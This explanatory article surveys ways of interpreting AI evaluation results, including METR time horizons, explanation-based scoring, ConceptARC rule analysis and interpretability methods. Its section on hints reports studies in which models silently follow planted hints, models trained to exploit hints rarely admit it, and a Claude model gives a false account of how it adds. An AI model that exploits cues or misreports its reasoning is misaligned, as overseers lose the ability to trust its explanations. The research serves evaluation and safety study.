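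The approach requires each model's size, which companies often keep secret. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, had no parameter counts for GPT-4o or o1. Someone still has to look at the loadings and decide what to call each ability.

### Measuring difficulty in hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses results in a familiar unit, time. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it.

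Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check whether the result is right. METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

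When METR has no reliable human times for a task, it uses an estimate, often from an expert. This is common for the longest tasks, which cost the most to time. METR (2026) reported in January that 31 of its 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and that it had measured human times for only five of those.

The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the length of a task, the probability of success is

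*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the time horizon and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is 50% whatever *β* is. Take a model with a horizon of eight hours and a *β* of 1. It should complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. If *β* is 0.5, the horizon is still eight hours, but the model reaches 80% only on tasks of half an hour or less. METR therefore gives a more complete picture when it reports an 80% horizon as well.

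By May 2026, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities models need for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The November update added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, some abilities were still improving exponentially. Exponential growth means the time horizon keeps doubling at regular intervals.

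The growth rate is more dependable than any particular horizon. A March analysis by METR (2026) looked at Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon, 12 hours. When the analyst changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell to nine hours, even though this was better than its real performance. The model's few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve, which moved its 50% point to longer tasks. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public, about 15% of the total, reduced the horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of them.

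The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. METR also averages only the successful attempts. People who gave up might have needed much longer, so the listed lengths may be too short. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

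A time horizon is not the length of time that an AI system can work by itself. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. It also doesn't mean that the system has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

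The comparison is also with a person who is new to the project, such as a freelancer in the first week. Someone who already knows the code would need less time, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do an experienced employee's day of work. The tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check. Newsroom America reports that, for the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

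The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between these tasks and real work is very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal AI use. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison uses horizons estimated from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so some of the difference may come from that conversion. But METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work.

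ADeLe also includes human time, as its volume scale, but Zhou and colleagues treat it as separate from ability. METR deals with the problem of the ten easy sums by excluding tasks that people could divide up. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Even so, two hours of tracking down a fault and two hours of designing an experiment have the same length on METR's scale. The horizon gives a sense of how difficult the tasks are for people, but readers have to look at the tasks to learn which abilities they require.

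### Asking people which skills matter

Another way to make results understandable is to ask people what they think a test requires. Mitts (2025), in *An Approach to Grounding AI Model Evaluations in Human-derived Criteria*, did this at Meta's AI research lab with two benchmarks about the physical world, Perception Test and OpenEQA. Eight people watched short videos and answered questions about them, such as where an object was after someone shuffled it. In hour-long interviews, they described how they reached their answers, then looked at an AI's answers to the same questions.

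Mitts identified six skills from the interviews: prioritising, memorising, interpreting, discerning, contextualising and empathising. In a survey, 1,515 people then rated how important each skill was. For Perception Test, about three quarters rated prioritising and memorising as very or extremely important. For OpenEQA, people gave the highest ratings to discerning, which means noticing differences between objects (83%), and contextualising, which means using memory to make inferences (80%).

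The names are easy to understand because they came from people describing their own thinking. But the ratings are weak evidence about the tests. Of the people who answered Perception Test questions about shuffled objects, repeated actions and sequences of letters, 58% rated empathising as very or extremely important, and that was the lowest-rated skill. People may have been reluctant to call any worthwhile skill unimportant. Many also assumed that the AI's wrong answers were right, and some doubted their own judgement when they disagreed with it. Mitts presents the study as a proof of concept and has not yet turned the skills into validated test questions.

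### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they give a reader, how well they predict new results and where they rely on someone's judgement.

| Method | What the reader gets | Prediction | Main human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task features (Burnell and colleagues) | Success rates under different conditions | Cut errors from 33.6% to 20.6% on one type of task | Which features should matter |
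| Demand and ability profiles (Zhou and colleagues) | Levels on 18 named scales | Best of three methods on unfamiliar benchmarks | The wording of the rubrics |
| Latent factors with size included (Kearns) | A few abilities that need names | Better than an existing method on left-out benchmarks | Which scores to include and what to call the factors |
| Time horizon (METR) | A number of hours | A steady trend, but rough for single tasks | Which tasks to include and how long the untimed ones take |
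| Interviews and surveys (Mitts) | Skills in everyday words | Not tested | Nearly everything |

The time horizon is the simplest result to read, but it is probably also the easiest to misunderstand, because "eight hours" sounds like it describes a working day. An ability profile takes longer to understand but is more useful to someone who wants to know whether a model can handle a particular kind of question. They can rate a few example questions with the rubrics and compare the resulting levels with the model's abilities.

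The timing of the judgement also matters. Someone writing a rubric has to define level 3 before seeing how any model does, so a critic can apply the same definition to an item and dispute its rating. A researcher names a factor after the calculation, when the choice of name can no longer affect how well the factor fits the data.

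## Can a model's own explanation be part of the test?

In each of these methods, someone other than the test-taker explains the result. Sugawara and colleagues also proposed asking the system for its reasons, so that a correct answer counts for more when the reasons are correct too. They call this explanation by design and propose it as a way to secure substantive validity, which requires evidence that test-takers answer by the intended process. Collecting human explanations for comparison is expensive, but they think a few test items could be enough.

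One question is where the princess wandered after escaping. A program that finds "the forest" just by looking for a place would also have to explain that "she" is the princess and that climbing out of the tower was the escape.

### Supporting sentences and derivations

Sugawara and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explanation, and credit the distinction to *R4C* (Inoue, Stenetorp and Inui, 2019). A justification consists of the facts that support an answer, such as the sentences about the tower and the forest. An introspective explanation gives the derivation, which is the steps from those facts to the answer. It can include common knowledge that the passage leaves out, such as the fact that leaving a tower by the window is a way of escaping.

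*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) tests justification with about 113,000 questions, each marked with the sentences that support its answer. *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering* (2020) reports that one system gave exactly the right answer to 49.5% of the questions, but gave both the right answer and the right set of sentences for only 22.3%. A variant of the system got about as many answers right (49.7%) but got both right for only 14.6%, a difference that comparing the answers alone would have missed.

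Inoue and colleagues object that picking the right sentence is not enough, because a sentence can contain several facts. One of their example sentences states that *Return to Olympus* is an album by Malfunkshun and that Malfunkshun is a rock band, but only the second fact matters for the answer. They therefore asked crowdworkers to write derivations for 4,588 HotpotQA questions. Each step in a derivation links two things with a verb phrase, as in "Andrew Wood / is a member of / Mother Love Bone".

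A system's score comes from pairing its steps with the steps in a human derivation and rating the similarity of each pair from 0 to 1. Suppose the system gives three steps, the human derivation has five, and the best pairing has similarities of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.8. These add up to 1.9, so precision is 1.9/3, or 63%, and recall is 1.9/5, or 38%.

The similarity rating is the weak point because it compares spelling. If we compute it as 1 minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer phrase, "is in" and "is located in" get only 0.38, while "is a member of" and "is not a member of" get 0.78. Inoue and colleagues reduce the problem of low ratings for phrases with the same meaning by collecting three human derivations per question and using the closest. This raised the score of derivations by qualified crowdworkers from 69% to 76%, but a phrase that is missing a "not"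 can still get a high rating.

The word "introspective" is also misleading. The score depends on whether a derivation resembles what people wrote, and nobody checks whether the system used those steps.

*ExpMRC* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that illustrates this problem. It multiplies the score for each answer by the score for its evidence, so good evidence for a wrong answer earns nothing. On English exam questions, a system based on BERT scored 68.1 for answers and 42.5 for evidence, but only 31.3 overall, compared with about 84 for people. On Wikipedia questions it almost matched people, with 83.6 overall against 84.7. But a separate rule chose that evidence after BERT had answered, by picking out the sentence that contained the answer. The evidence was usually right, but it had no connection with how BERT had found the answer.

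### Questions that depend on each other

Designers can also link questions so that answering one correctly requires having answered others. For example, a system might have to identify who escaped, and from where, before identifying where the princess wandered. Sugawara and colleagues mention a 2018 dataset by Dalvi and colleagues whose questions follow the steps of a scientific process, and CoQA, a set of conversations in which later questions use pronouns for people and things from earlier ones.

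Kawabata and Sugawara (2023), in *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension*, built a test of this kind from 943 multiple-choice questions taken from graduate admission exams. Crowdworkers wrote a reason why each option was right or wrong. The four reasons became the options for up to four follow-up questions, each about why one of the original options was right or wrong. Because the follow-ups share the same options, a system has to read the question and can't succeed by picking whichever reason sounds best.

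InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, answered 71.8% of the main questions correctly. It answered a main question and all its follow-ups correctly only 18.2% of the time, the best result among the models in the main comparison. Models could usually explain why the right option was right (up to 90.0%) but were much worse at explaining why the others were wrong (up to 59.1%, compared with 78.9% for people).

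Follow-up questions about wrong options often contain "not", which might have confused the models. Kawabata and Sugawara checked this by removing the questions and asking InstructGPT to match each option directly with its reason. It succeeded for 89.7% of the right options and 31.5% of the wrong ones, so the wording was not the main problem.

These models are several generations old, but the human results still matter for designing such tests. People got 91.5% of the main questions right but answered the whole linked set correctly for only 52.9%, even though each answer was a majority vote of three. A low score on linked questions therefore doesn't prove that someone picked the main answer for bad reasons, and it needs to be compared with a human score.

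### Correct grids and unintended rules

The most detailed recent study of this kind uses puzzles instead of reading. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), by Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, introduced puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The benchmark has 480 tests, covering 16 concepts with ten puzzles each and three test grids per puzzle.

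In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave these tests to three reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. They asked each model for both the finished grid and the rule in words. The models received the grids either as text, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, or as images. The researchers compared the models' answers with grids and rules from people who had solved the same puzzles as images for the 2023 study.

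The team then sorted the rules by hand into three classes:

- **Intended:** the rule fits the examples and uses the concept that the designers had in mind.
- **Unintended:** the rule fits the examples but relies on some other pattern.
- **Incorrect:** the rule does not fit the examples.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fits all the examples, but only by coincidence, since the colour numbers are arbitrary. It gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

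An unintended rule can also produce the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the least frequent colour numbers and took the second smallest, which happened to be the colour in the middle.

With text input, OpenAI's o3 gave an unintended rule for 20.9% of its correct grids and an incorrect rule for another 6.3%. The figures for people were 3.2% and 4.1%, although 18.8% of their rules were missing or too unclear to classify. The table shows how the models' results change when the rule counts as well. All three models could write and run Python code in these tests.

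| Model | Text: correct grid | Text: correct grid and intended rule | Images: correct grid | Images: intended rule, whatever the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 55% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 44% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 44% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When only the grids are scored, o3 does slightly better with text than people do with images (73%). If a correct grid counts only when it comes with an intended rule, o3 falls to 55% and people to between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of their unclassified rules were right. Gemini's lead over Claude also disappears.

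With images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid. Many of their errors came from misreading the image, such as getting the grid's size wrong. Beger and colleagues found errors of this kind in 49% of o3's image tests and 77% of Gemini's. They conclude that accuracy alone can overestimate a model's grasp of these concepts with text and underestimate it with images.

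The classification depends partly on judgement. When four annotators independently classified 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed 84.8% of the time on average.

The comparison with people is less secure, because people never saw the colour numbers. They might have used number patterns too if they had been given a page of digits, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that others had taken high scores with this same text format as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and that the unintended rules undermine that inference regardless of how people would have done. If the test were meant to measure the ability to find any rule that fits, an unintended rule should count as fully correct.

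### A correct explanation of the wrong process

Beger and colleagues treat the stated rules as reasonable stand-ins for the models' reasoning because a model's rule matched its own grid in more than 90% of the cases they could check, whether or not the grid was correct.

This shows that the two parts of the answer are consistent, but not that the model used the rule to make the grid. Suppose the lookup table with the 100 single-digit sums also printed a sentence after each answer: "I added the digits and carried a 1 if the result was 10 or more." The sentence would describe a correct method and match every answer, but it would be false because the table doesn't add anything. A real model can also give a false account of its method, as researchers at Anthropic found when they compared a Claude model's explanation of its addition with its internals.

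The rules also varied from one attempt to the next. When the researchers ran 48 of the tests three times, each model's rule stayed in the same class on all three runs only about 55% of the time. The stated rules can't show whether a model solved the same puzzle in different ways or solved it in one way and described it differently each time.

### Do models mention the hints they use?

To catch an unfaithful explanation, researchers need to know something about the real cause of an answer. One way is to supply the cause themselves. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a model switched to the hinted answer, checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their study Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chen and colleagues also trained models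 with rewards for exploiting hints, and those models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and another that it came from a stolen answer key. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

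These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the two studies probably differed in what they counted as acknowledging a hint. Even within Young's study, Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3% or 98.9% depending on how the same responses were classified. Every model failed to acknowledge some hints, but no single rate describes reasoning models in general.

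Where the explanation appears also matters. A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. This is a problem for explanation by design because a test would normally score the explanation in the final answer. The rules in the ConceptARC study were also part of the models' answers.

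Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short text can't report everything that happens in a large network. They took explanations that had failed the hint test, mostly from small models, and replaced each with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In many of their comparisons, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, so the explanations in those cases had contributed to the answer even though they omitted the hint.

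The researchers also sampled many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. A model that mentioned it only 13% of the time would do about as well (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 89%), and someone who read just one of its explanations would usually see no mention of the hint. With two less obvious kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference.

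A reader who wants to know why a model chose an answer needs to know about any hint that changed the answer. An explanation that leaves out the hint can mislead as badly as a false one, even though Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of an explanation false. If a model solves a problem without writing out any reasoning, there is no text to check for a mention of a hint.

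### Marking the rule as a second answer

A tester can still mark a model's stated rule as right or wrong, separately from its answer, without believing that the model used the rule. Similarly, a pupil who copies a sum from a neighbour but can explain carrying correctly has shown some knowledge of arithmetic.

Explaining an answer requires an extra skill. Almost a fifth of the people who solved a ConceptARC test gave no rule that the researchers could classify, and some of them may have understood the puzzle. Separate scores for the answer and the rule are therefore more informative than a single combined score like the one in ExpMRC, because a reader can see when a model found the right rule but misread the image.

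Having people judge every rule is slow. *PotARCin* (2026) tests a model's grasp of each puzzle rule in five ways. In one, the model must state the rule in a form that a computer can run. A tester can then run the rule on grids the model has never seen and check the results automatically. (The name "PotARCin" refers to "Potemkin understanding", the appearance of grasping a concept without the competence behind it.)

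New grids are also becoming easier to produce. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that represents each puzzle as a program, so it can make many test grids for the same rule. The generator was used to create 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each, instead of the original three.

The extra grids make lucky rules much less likely to pass. In one of the original puzzles, the answer depended on whether some shapes were horizontal or vertical. A rule from o3 ignored this, but there were only two plausible answers, so it would have about a 50% chance of passing one test grid. Its chance would fall to about 12.5% with three grids and 0.1% with ten.

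On the new puzzles, the best openly available model that Mondorf and colleagues tested got 63.5% of the individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of these failures may be slips in applying the right rule. A model that has inferred the rule and applies it correctly to each grid 90% of the time will get all ten right only 35% of the time.

A model's stated rule can help separate slips from misunderstandings because it predicts where the errors should fall. Gemini's rule for the puzzle about the top and bottom objects is to remove the two smallest shapes. A tester can make a new grid with the smallest shape in the middle, where the intended rule would keep it. If the model removes that shape, and keeps doing so on similar grids, its stated rule describes its behavior well. If its errors follow no pattern, they are more likely to be slips.

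The lookup table whose explanation describes carrying would fail this check, because it has no answers to three-digit sums. A bigger table that also stored those answers would pass, even though its explanation of how it adds would still be false.

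## What can looking inside a model add to a test score?

A model's score and its own explanation can both be misleading about how it works, so researchers have to investigate the process itself. They sometimes find that it is quite different from the one the test's designers had in mind.

### Comparing a model with a careful reader

In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) first wrote down the steps a careful reader would take to answer certain kinds of question, then checked whether models relied on the same information. One question asks which film came out earlier, *Blind Shaft* (2003) or *The Mask of Fu Manchu* (1932). A careful reader would work out that the question is about release dates, find both dates in the passage and choose the smaller one because of the word "earlier".

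The researchers trained five models from the BERT family and tested them by changing questions so that the right answer changed too, for example by replacing "earlier" with "later". A model that ignored this word would name the same film both times and get one question wrong. The best model, RoBERTa-large, scored 99.4 on the original questions and 98.9 on the reversed ones. But its training questions had included both "earlier" and "later", and its score dropped to 77.2 on opposites that were not in the training data. It had apparently learned how particular words work, but not how to make comparisons in general.

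The models did worse on questions that depend on who a pronoun refers to. The researchers added a sentence to each of 100 passages to change the right answer to a different person, and RoBERTa-large's score fell from 92.0 to 70.7.

They also estimated how much each word mattered to the model. If a model works like a careful reader, "earlier" should matter more than less relevant words in the question. One method, occlusion, hides a word and measures how much the model's support for its answer changes. Another, integrated gradients, uses the network's calculations to estimate how sensitive the answer is to each word. The expected words stood out in 67% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 16% for the smallest model under occlusion, but in 34% and 86% under integrated gradients. Someone who used only one method could have concluded that larger models read more carefully or less carefully, depending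 on the method.

For the pronoun questions, the researchers also wrote a simple shortcut program that finds the sentence most similar to the question and picks out a name of the right type. Its best score was 21.5, while even the smallest BERT model scored 50.9. The models were not reliably following the expected steps, but they were doing more than this shortcut, and these results don't show which process they used.

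These models are long out of date, but the paper's definition of competence is still useful. A competent system gets the answers right, relies mainly on information that a competent person would find relevant, and still does both in unfamiliar cases that would not trouble a person. It does not have to follow the same steps as a person. A model that predicted patients' health from an undiscovered interaction between drugs could qualify, because experts would accept the connection once they saw it, but a model that used the release dates of Marvel films could not.

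### How a Claude model adds

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) takes a more direct approach. It looks inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traces how they affect one another as the model answers a question.

One question was 36 + 59, which the model answered without writing out any steps. Two paths worked in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, and the other found the last digit from the memorised fact that a 6 and a 9 make a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

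This mechanism combines the toy programs, with a stored table for single digits and a rough calculation in place of the carrying loop. Knowing this helps a tester predict mistakes. If the rough estimate is off by more than 5, the model should give a number that has the right last digit but is wrong by 10. Suppose it estimates 32 + 47 as about 73. It would then give 69 instead of 79, because 69 is closer to 73. A pupil who forgets to carry would not make this mistake, because the sum has nothing to carry. A tester could look for such errors in a long list of wrong answers, and finding none would count against this account of the mechanism.

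The tracing also connected tasks that seem unrelated. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of a journal, published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, the predicted year changed to 1998. A model may therefore use part of the same mechanism on a test of arithmetic and a test of academic references.

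A model's internals can also help show whether it has memorised an answer. A model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas could have learned to say "Austin". Anthropic found that Claude represented Texas as an intermediate step. When the researchers replaced that representation with one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that Claude combined two facts, which the right answer alone could not show.

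However, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. In 2025, understanding the result for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. At three hours per item, analysing one model on a 1,000-item benchmark would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

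### Profiling benchmarks by damaging a model

A cheaper method gives up on tracing individual answers and uses a model's internals to characterise whole tests. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, damaged a model in ten different ways and measured how much each kind of damage lowered its benchmark scores. They chose ten abilities, based on theories of human intelligence:

- reasoning by analogy
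- common sense about causes
- recalling details from a passage
- deduction
- induction, or finding the rule behind a pattern
- long-term knowledge
- quantitative reasoning
- understanding relationships between people or things
- spatial reasoning
- temporal reasoning

The procedure has four steps:

1. Use a language model to write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability.
2. Estimate how important each of the model's weights is for answering each set.
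3. For each ability, make a copy of the model and set the most important 1.024% of the weights in its MLP layers to zero. These layers process each word's representation separately, while attention layers move information between words.
4. Compare the damaged copies with the original on ordinary benchmarks.

The importance of a weight is a rough estimate of how much the model's error would change if the weight were set to zero. It is the size of the weight multiplied by the slope of the error, ignoring the sign. The slope is how quickly the error changes as the weight changes, and setting a weight to zero changes it by its full size. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 has an importance of 0.1, and so does a weight of 0.1 with a slope of 1.

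The result for each ability and benchmark is an Ability Impact Score:

impact = (*P* − *P*<sub>ablated</sub>) / (*P* − *P*<sub>chance</sub>)

Here *P* is the original model's score, *P*<sub>ablated</sub> is the damaged copy's score and *P*<sub>chance</sub> is the score from guessing. An impact of 0 means the damage didn't change the score, and an impact of 1 means the score fell to what guessing would get.

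Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored 0.773 on GSM8K, the collection of grade-school math word problems. The model has to write out its answers, so guessing would score about 0. Without the weights for quantitative reasoning, it scored 0.742, which gives an impact of (0.773 − 0.742) / 0.773, or about 0.04. Without the weights for recalling details, it scored 0.735, an impact of about 0.05. By this measure, the model's GSM8K score depended slightly more on recalling details of the question than on quantitative reasoning.

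Kim and colleagues left the attention layers alone because damaging the whole network destroyed too much, reducing both of these GSM8K scores to about 0.1 or less. In one example, a copy with damage only to its MLP layers still wrote fluently but calculated that someone who walks for five minutes in each of 40 working hours walks for 12,000 minutes, when the right answer is 200. A copy with damage throughout the network started repeating the same sums.

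All ten benchmarks depended on more than one ability, and often not mainly on the one their names suggest.

| Benchmark | Ability suggested by its name or purpose | Impact of that ability | Ability with the highest impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | Long-term knowledge (0.091) |
| LogiQA | Deduction | 0.019 | Common sense and temporal reasoning (0.033 each) |
| CommonsenseQA | Common sense | 0.026 | Induction (0.064) |
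| Natural Questions Open | Long-term knowledge | 0.086 | Spatial reasoning (0.094) |

The sizes of these scores are doubtful. The table uses the paper's full results, which list an impact of 0.060 for quantitative reasoning on GSM8K, but the impact calculated from the paper's raw accuracies is 0.040. For recalling details on Natural Questions Open, the full results list 0.088, while the raw accuracies give 0.33. Where raw accuracies are available, the listed scores within a benchmark differ from the calculated ones by similar factors, so the order of abilities within a benchmark is probably more reliable than comparisons between benchmarks.

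Even the ranking of abilities by impact can be hard to believe. On CommonsenseQA, common sense is tied for the lowest impact of the ten abilities. Perhaps the benchmark requires little common sense, at least of the kind in the 2,000 questions. But the procedure may also have picked the wrong weights, or the model may have other weights that can serve the same function.

Removing the weights for long-term knowledge, quantitative reasoning or relationships slightly raised the model's score on LogiQA. Kim and colleagues suggest that these abilities interfere with its logical reasoning. But the listed impacts imply gains of less than one percentage point, which could easily be noise.

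If a profile describes the benchmark, it should not depend much on which model the researchers damage. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other small models and compared the profiles on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.64, and every comparison was above 0.5, which they take as broad agreement.

But 0.5 is a very low threshold on this scale. Two profiles with the abilities in exactly opposite orders, each with ten values evenly spaced from 0 to 1, also have a similarity of about 0.64 under the paper's formula with base-2 logarithms. The average is therefore weak evidence that the models share a profile, and each profile is better understood as describing one model on one benchmark.

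Weights are called deduction weights because they matter for 2,000 questions that people call deduction questions; nothing in the weights themselves identifies them that way. To check these names, ten volunteers, all postgraduates or early-career researchers, read 50 questions apiece and chose the ability each required. They chose the intended ability 92.2% of the time, with rates from 74% to 100% depending on the ability.

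The method therefore needs ten explained tests before it can explain an eleventh, and its explanations can be no better than those of the original ten. Like the people who checked the ADeLe ratings, the volunteers judged the questions only by reading them. If the deduction questions can be answered with a shortcut, the procedure will find the weights for the shortcut and label them as deduction.

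### What a model loses when a part is set to zero

A further problem is that a part can be essential to an answer without containing anything specific to it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) demonstrated this with a small Qwen model and ten two-option questions about capital cities. It measured the model's margin, which is how strongly the model favours the right option over the wrong one. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect.

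When Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the margin barely changed. Their values were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on this constant signal, but there was no sign that the signal contained anything about Paris in particular, so this dependence doesn't show that the neurons store knowledge about capitals.

Benchmark Profiling also sets parts of a model to zero, so it could lead to the same mistake. Weights that matter for 2,000 questions about analogies may matter for almost any question in English. Comparing ten kinds of damage helps, because a general loss should show up in all of them. On GSM8K, all ten impacts are between 0.044 and 0.091, roughly as expected if much of the damage was general.

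### When an interpretation can count as an evaluation

Despite problems like these, researchers have proposed making interpretation part of how people evaluate models. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that it can be, provided its claims meet the standards of other sciences. A claim about a mechanism should be falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove it wrong; reproducible, meaning that researchers find the same mechanism again in new runs and on different data; and predictive, meaning that it leads to correct expectations about cases nobody has tried.

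They connect each standard with a use. Falsifiable claims help developers repair a known fault, because if a developer has found the real cause, changing it should remove the fault. Reproducible claims help detect bad reasoning behind acceptable answers. Predictive claims help find weaknesses before anyone has written a test for them.

Their example of acceptable output with a questionable cause is a program that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish. Spanish requires a gender here, and the program uses the masculine *el doctor*. This translation is valid, so it would count as correct on a test. But the program may have used the masculine because it associates doctors with men.

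Suppose a researcher finds a neuron that causes the masculine form, and every doctor in the training data is a man. That data can't show whether the neuron detects doctors or men, but sentences about female doctors can. If the neuron is also active for female doctors, it probably detects doctors, and the program has the bias. If it is active only for men, it is just responding to the gender already given in the sentence.

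Lee and colleagues find some cases where interpretation has led to useful repairs. One model for assessing knee arthritis from X-rays had to base its prediction on concepts that medical experts had chosen. Its performance improved significantly when experts corrected its mistakes about those concepts.

They also give examples of failure, many of which involve sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down a model's activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can strengthen or weaken a feature to change what the model does, but the same change may work on some inputs and fail or have side effects on others. In one study, researchers used chat conversations to find a feature for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text.

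Lee and colleagues rate four common families of methods against their standards, and none meets all three.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks, which force a model to use named concepts | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps, which show which words a model draws on | No | No | No |
| Probes, which are small programs trained to detect a concept in a model's activity | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

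These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and the paper has no new experiments. The standards are still useful for judging the studies above. For example, the account of Claude's addition is falsifiable because it implies particular mistakes. The profile of GSM8K has not clearly been reproduced in other models.

An interpretation that met all three standards would be a good way to evaluate a model, but it would still need an account of what the task requires. For example, finding that a neuron detects doctors isn't enough to show that a translation is biased. That conclusion also requires a view about what a translator should do when a sentence doesn't specify someone's gender.

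### Many explanations for one behaviour

The translator's neuron had two possible interpretations because the data was limited. In *very* small networks, researchers can check every possible input and still find many interpretations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks to compute XOR, a logical function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. There are several ways to compute it from simpler steps, such as:

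- (*A* or *B*) and not (*A* and *B*)
- (*A* and not *B*) or (*B* and not *A*)

Both give the right output for all four possible inputs, but they use different intermediate steps. It seems reasonable to expect that looking inside a network would reveal which steps it uses.

An exhaustive search of a network with two hidden layers of three units each found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that could each compute XOR perfectly without the rest. On average, each circuit's activity was consistent with about 536 interpretations of the circuit as a series of logical steps.

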